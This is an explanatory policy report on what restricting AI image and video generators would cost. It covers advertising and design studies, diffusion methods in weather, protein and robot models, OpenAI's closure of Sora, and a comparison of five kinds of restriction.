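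Experiments summarised by New York University's Stern School of Business found that ads made entirely by AI drew up to 19% more clicks than ads by human experts. On a platform like the one in *AI Disguise*, where about 73 of every 10,000 showings led to a click, that would mean up to 14 more clicks per 10,000 showings. A carefully tuned system also beat human designers in a live campaign, according to INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026). But clicks measure the advertiser's gain, and the public gains much less if a better picture of a sofa only draws a customer away from another furniture shop.

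Even a mild restriction, such as mandatory labelling, can reduce these gains. In a field test described in The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*, ads that disclosed AI use had a click-through rate about 31.5% below that of unlabelled human-made ads. The EU requires a visible label only on deepfakes, so most drawings and decorative borders would avoid this loss. Some of the lost clicks come from people who would rather not buy from an AI-made ad, and the label helps them.

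Time savings in design are less clear. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026) gave a random half of 50 product designers and a random half of 50 product managers access to Figma Make, which turns written requests into working app screens. Everyone had to convert a social media app to dark mode, add a menu item and make a comment panel open on a click. Among those who finished, people with the tool took about 20% less time.

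Most of that gain went to the managers. The designers as a group did not save a statistically significant amount of time, and they saved time only on the hardest task. The researchers all work for Figma, although an outside firm ran the sessions. Counting only the people who finished could also exaggerate the benefit if some gave up because the tool slowed them down. Figma Make uses a language model to write code, so the trial is better evidence about AI design tools in general than about picture generators.

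In film, the best-known figure comes from Netflix's co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, who said in July 2025 that generative AI had let the makers of *El Eternauta*, an Argentine science-fiction series, finish a shot of a collapsing building ten times faster than with traditional visual effects. He said the series couldn't have afforded the shot otherwise. This is one company's account of one shot, but it is a believable example of AI letting a modest production do something it previously couldn't.

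People who save time with AI may not keep the benefit. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), based on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, suggests that when clients have the same tools, prices come to reflect the shorter working time. A freelancer who used to charge for five hours' work on a logo may soon be able to charge for only one. Skill still helps, though. In *Expertise elevates AI usage* (2025), professional artists got better results than laypeople using the same image generator.

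Measuring clicks and hours also leaves out some benefits. Someone who can't hold a pencil can create a picture by describing it, and a game master can illustrate a character while the players are still talking about her.

Few of these users need realistic nudes of real people or scenes of ballot fraud, so a narrow rule against such pictures would affect them little, apart from blocking some harmless images by mistake. A rule against realistic pictures of people or food would block much of what advertisers use the tools for.

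### The same method in weather, proteins and robot arms

The noise-removal procedure used in image generators works on almost anything a computer can store as numbers. GenCast, a weather model that Google DeepMind published in 2024, applies it to weather maps of the globe. These maps resemble pictures, but while a pixel has three numbers for its colour, each point on the map has more than 80, for quantities such as temperature, wind and pressure at different heights.

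GenCast's developers trained it on about 40 years of weather records. The training program took two maps from 12 hours apart and calculated how the weather changed over the following 12 hours. It added noise to that change, and the network learned to recover it. The two earlier maps did the job that a caption does for a picture. To make a forecast, the program works as follows:

1. It starts with random numbers at every point on the globe.
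2. It removes the noise over about 20 steps, guided by the two latest maps, until a plausible change in the weather remains.
3. It adds this change to the latest map, which gives the weather 12 hours ahead.
4. It treats the new map as the latest one and repeats the process. Thirty rounds produce a 15-day forecast.
5. It starts again from different noise to produce another possible future. If a cyclone reaches a city in 15 of 50 futures, the forecast gives a 30% chance.

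The last step prevents blurring, which is also a problem for picture generators. A network that made a single best guess would average all the possible futures and show the cyclone as a faint smear along the coast. GenCast was more accurate than the leading European ensemble forecast on 97.2% of 1,320 measures, and it could produce a 15-day forecast in about eight minutes on one specialised chip.

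AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs introduced in 2024, does something similar with molecules. It starts with a random cloud of atoms and, guided by a protein's chemical sequence, removes the noise from their positions until they form that protein, along with any drug molecule attached to it. Researchers have also used noise removal to reconstruct clear MRI scans from incomplete measurements, which could shorten the time patients spend in the scanner.

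Robots can use noise removal to choose movements. Diffusion Policy, a method published in 2023, starts with a random series of arm movements and refines it based on what the camera shows. If some people demonstrated a task by moving the arm to the left of a mug and others by moving it to the right, the average of their movements would hit the mug, but noise removal settles on one side.

None of these systems needs the parameters of an image generator, and a rule against sexual deepfakes wouldn't affect the weather records used to train GenCast. But they benefited from image research. GenCast and AlphaFold 3 both use techniques from a 2022 paper by Nvidia researchers, who had tested them on small images. If governments had banned all research on image generation before then, these systems might have taken longer to develop. But the benefit came through published research and didn't depend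 on a public app.

Scientists can also switch methods. AlphaFold 2, which made protein prediction famous, didn't use diffusion, and neither does WeatherNext 2, the faster weather model that Google released in November 2025. Image developers can switch too. Hawkins and colleagues note that the first version of DALL-E, in 2021, was an autoregressive model, which builds a picture piece by piece, much as a chatbot builds a sentence. A law against "diffusion models" would therefore cover some weather models and miss some image generators, which is another reason for legislators to define the forbidden images instead.

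### Video generators as simulators

Video generators are harder to separate from useful research, because for some purposes the video itself is what researchers need. An ordinary generator can continue a clip. If its training data also record what a driver or robot did at each moment, it can learn how the same scene continues after different actions:

next frames = prediction from (recent frames + chosen action)

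Developers can connect such a model to the program that drives a car. When the program brakes in response to the generated frames, the model generates what the car's cameras would record next. The program can practise reacting to a simulated child running out between parked vans a thousand times without endangering anyone. It can also practise events that test drivers rarely encounter.

Several companies already work this way. In February 2026 the driverless taxi company Waymo introduced a simulator, based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that generates both camera images and laser-sensor readings. Google DeepMind reported in December 2025 that it had used Veo, its commercial video generator, to compare programs for controlling a two-armed robot, and had checked the results against more than 1,600 real trials. Nvidia publishes the weights of its Cosmos models so that other companies can build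 simulators for robots and cars.

A simulator like this is useful only to the extent that it models motion accurately. If each simulated second had a 1% chance of containing something physically impossible, such as a cyclist passing through a lamp post, about 45% of one-minute drives would contain at least one such error. A driving program could learn the wrong behavior from these errors, so developers still need tests on real roads.

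Some restrictions on image generators would therefore affect safety work on cars. Removing sexual images from a simulator's training data should do no harm, but removing images of children, as child-safety groups recommend, could. Creţu and colleagues' filtered models became worse at drawing playgrounds, and a simulator with that fault is a poor place to test a car that will drive past real ones. In this case, the better choice is to remove the sexual content and keep the images of children.

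Cosmos is also one of the ten open-weight video model families that Kamachee and colleagues examined for links to sexual deepfakes. Although its main purpose is industrial, a limit on publishing realistic video models would cover it unless the law made an exception.

### What OpenAI kept when it closed Sora

On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, its video generator. The app went offline on 26 April and the programming interface was due to follow on 24 September, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI sets two-stage Sora shutdown*. OpenAI kept the researchers, and a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* said they would continue to work on "world simulation research to advance robotics".

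Research was part of OpenAI's plan for Sora from the start. OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024) called the model a foundation for AI that understands and simulates reality, and *Sora 2 is here* (2025) described more capable simulation as critical for training models that deeply understand the physical world.

AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) recounts months of complaints about deepfakes before OpenAI closed Sora, but the company told Information Age that it did so because it had to reserve its computing power for "the highest-value uses". Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, also blamed a lack of computing power in an interview quoted in The Decoder's *Disney pulls out of OpenAI partnership*, and added that the decision was "not a 'never'".

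Sora was also doing badly as a business. Axios reports that downloads had fallen 45% by January. According to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, the service was losing roughly $1 million a day, and OpenAI had reportedly moved Sora's processors to a new model, code-named Spud, that runs coding and business products. The processors were probably more important than the money, because closing Sora saved little cash relative to OpenAI's operating loss, which averaged about $118 million a day later in the year.

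A company can therefore withdraw a generator from the public and keep studying the technology behind it. This supports the idea of restricting products while leaving research alone. It is less clear whether the research thrived afterwards. Bill Peebles, who led Sora, announced his departure within a month, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026). In November OpenAI disbanded its separate robotics team and moved the researchers into its main research group.

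*OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI made that second change, by its own account, after its researchers found that general models such as GPT-6 Astra could control robots directly, although it hadn't designed them specially for robots. At the start of the year, the researchers had expected to build robotics on models like Sora. In an Nvidia study cited in *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains* (O'Shei, 2026), GPT-6 Astra completed 74.8% of simulated handling tasks, compared with 51.0% for specialised robot models.

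*OpenAI撤销机器人团队* (宋, 2026), a Chinese account of the same study, notes that the higher score depended on OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, and that the model scored 66.3% without it. O'Shei adds that a huge model in a distant data centre may respond too slowly for a factory, and that robots on factory floors collect data that general training sets lack. Still, 66.3% is well above 51.0%. If general models continue to improve at this, robotics may depend less on video generators than OpenAI assumed in March, and restrictions on video would harm it less.

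### Why a voluntary closure isn't a test of a ban

OpenAI chose to give up a product that was losing money and users. A legal ban would also apply to profitable products, including the image generator in ChatGPT, which OpenAI kept. The ban would take away income that could have paid for research.

In October 2026, OpenAI was also reportedly in talks to let a start-up for film-makers adapt and sell Sora. Peebles is one of the start-up's founders, with the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg, according to 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026). The terms were unsettled, and it wasn't clear whether the start-up would get the model's weights. Under a ban, OpenAI couldn't sell Sora, and investors would have little reason to support a company that might want to buy it.

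xAI and Google "forged ahead" with video while OpenAI withdrew, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*. OpenAI's researchers could still read other laboratories' papers, hire people with experience of video models and learn from competitors' products. An industry-wide ban would remove some of these opportunities, and cautious lawyers might advise laboratories to avoid even research that was technically legal.

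### A leading developer without an image generator

Anthropic is better evidence that most of AI doesn't need a public picture generator. Its help page *Can Claude produce images?* explains that its chatbot, Claude, doesn't generate photos or illustrations the way image-generation tools do. Yet *5 Disadvantages Of Using Claude You Need To Know About* (Adorno, 2026) counts Claude among the top AI tools, alongside ChatGPT and Gemini, and lists the missing generator as a drawback for some users.

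Anthropic's success shows that a developer can compete at the top in writing and programming without offering an image generator. It can't show how much image generation helps or hinders a developer, since OpenAI and Google offer generators and are also among the leaders. Claude can analyse images that users upload, so Anthropic needs models that have learned from images. A strict rule on training images could therefore affect Anthropic, even though a rule on image generators mostly wouldn't.

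Claude also draws by writing code that a computer turns into diagrams and charts. O’Shei (2026), in *Code generation beats diffusion for technical graphics*, considers this more practical for technical drawings because a user can correct a misspelled label without regenerating the whole picture. In October 2026 Anthropic began testing Claude Motion, a tool for animated explainers (Anthropic, *Build live dashboards and animate explainers with Claude*, 2026). TecStudio's *Claude Fable 5.2 pinta imagens com centenas de milhares de pinceladas simuladas* (2026) reports an Anthropic developer's account of the model painting pictures with code, using hundreds of thousands of simulated brushstrokes and no separate image model.

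A ban on all AI-made pictures would be difficult to draft because general models can also draw pictures by writing code. If the ban exempted code-drawn pictures, people could use the exemption to make some of the forbidden images as code-drawn pictures became more realistic. If it included them, it would cover the general models that companies use for programming, and a request for a bar chart might count as image generation.

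### Would rules written for art spread to the rest of AI?

In December 2022, artists were protesting against AI pictures on the portfolio site ArtStation, and some were raising money for a lobbyist. Some people who feared that advanced AI could cause human extinction saw the artists as useful allies, because stricter copyright might slow AI down. Barnett (2022) argued against the alliance in *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. He used "neo-luddites" to mean people who oppose AI to protect workers' incomes. The term comes from the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century.

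Barnett agreed that more time to make AI safe would be good. But he objected that AI progress depends on computing power, data and better algorithms, and that restricting only one of these changes the kind of AI companies build rather than simply slowing progress. If Congress allowed commercial models to learn only from very permissively licensed material, such as works whose copyright has expired, the resulting models might resemble a person from 95 years ago. Researchers might also lack data that would help them make models behave well, and the rule could be hard to repeal.

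He allowed one exception. If very powerful AI were less than five years away, accepting poorly designed rules from friendly groups would be "desperate, but sensible".

The best reply came from Stephen Casper, who later worked with Kamachee on the study of video deepfakes. In a comment under the essay, he argued that people can cooperate with artists on particular measures without adopting their whole programme. He thought the worst harm from image generators was sexual deepfakes used for harassment and blackmail, and he cared little about imitation of style. He also doubted that Congress would pass anything like Barnett's copyright law. Even if it did, he wrote, what mattered was whether the law would hinder safety research more than it hindered risky research, and Barnett hadn't explained why it would.

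Casper largely agreed with Barnett about spillover. He expected restrictive copyright rules for image models to reduce companies' income and set precedents for other kinds of AI, which he counted as an advantage because he wanted to slow risky AI down. Someone who mainly wants useful AI to continue undisturbed should therefore take their shared prediction seriously, whichever of them is right about whether spillover is good.

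One commenter pointed out that many visual artists wanted consent and payment, so companies could still buy modern material. Another thought that stricter copyright wouldn't block the data most helpful for safety, such as people's ratings of a model's answers, because it wasn't public anyway. These replies weaken the claim that AI would be stuck in the 1920s. Paid licences would still favour companies with money, though, and a university laboratory might not be able to afford them.

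Later events suggest that a restriction's effect on the rest of AI depends on what it covers. American courts are applying the same fair-use test to pictures and books, so a ruling that training on illustrations is illegal could also affect chatbots. The EU's ban on nudification tools doesn't extend to other AI in this way, because its recital 12 leaves developers free to build the underlying capabilities and a language model can write software without being able to generate fake nudes.

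### Five restrictions compared

The entries below are judgements, since the costs depend heavily on how a legislator writes each rule.

| Restriction | Everyday image and video work | Research that shares the methods | Other AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties for users | Almost no loss | Almost no loss | No loss |
| Refusal by hosted services | Some over-blocking | Little loss if researchers can run their own models | Little loss |
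| Filtering of training data | Small loss for sexual content, large if all people go | No loss for weather or proteins, possibly serious for simulators | Little loss, unless the rule also covers text or image analysis |
| Limits on open release | Fewer cheap tools that people can adapt | Serious loss for universities and safety researchers | Depends on whether language models are included |
| Ban on all generation | Nearly total loss | Loss of simulators and some medical imaging unless exempt | Could reach models that draw with code |

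Penalties for users burden honest people the least because someone who makes birthday cards does not have to do anything to comply. A vaguely defined offence can still discourage people from making lawful pictures, as California's election law did with parody.

Making hosted services refuse harmful requests costs more, and the cost falls disproportionately on small companies. If filters, complaints staff and legal advice cost every provider at least $200,000 a year, a company that makes a billion pictures a year would pay at least 0.02 cents for each. A start-up that makes a million would pay at least 20 cents, which might exceed what it charges. Rules that large companies can easily afford to follow can then keep smaller ones out of the market. Governments could reduce this burden by funding free filters and publishing tests that show small developers what counts as adequate. Exempting small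 companies would be riskier, because small companies run many of the undressing apps.

Filtering does little harm to useful AI development when the unwanted material is easy to recognise and has no other use. The harm grows quickly when the filter also removes material showing ordinary people. Small developers usually start from someone else's trained model and can't filter training data they never had. They would have to choose a well-filtered base model or pay to train a new one.

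Limits on open release would hurt research on the safeguards. Researchers needed open-weight models such as Stable Diffusion and Wan to test steering, concept erasure and HARU's protected photographs. A hosted service usually doesn't let outsiders change the model or examine a half-finished picture.

Providers could give approved researchers deeper access, but then each company would decide who may look for faults in its product. A student without a well-known supervisor might never get approval. Researchers could keep using existing open models, although their results may not carry over to new ones. Releasing models openly after a few months of hosting would do much less damage to this research than a permanent limit.

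A ban on all generation would end nearly every direct benefit, and its effect on research would depend on the exemptions. An exemption for universities wouldn't cover car makers and robotics companies, which use simulators commercially. Legislators could instead exempt pictures that only a machine or a company's own engineers will see. That would protect a simulated street full of pedestrians but still forbid a film-maker from generating a collapsing building.
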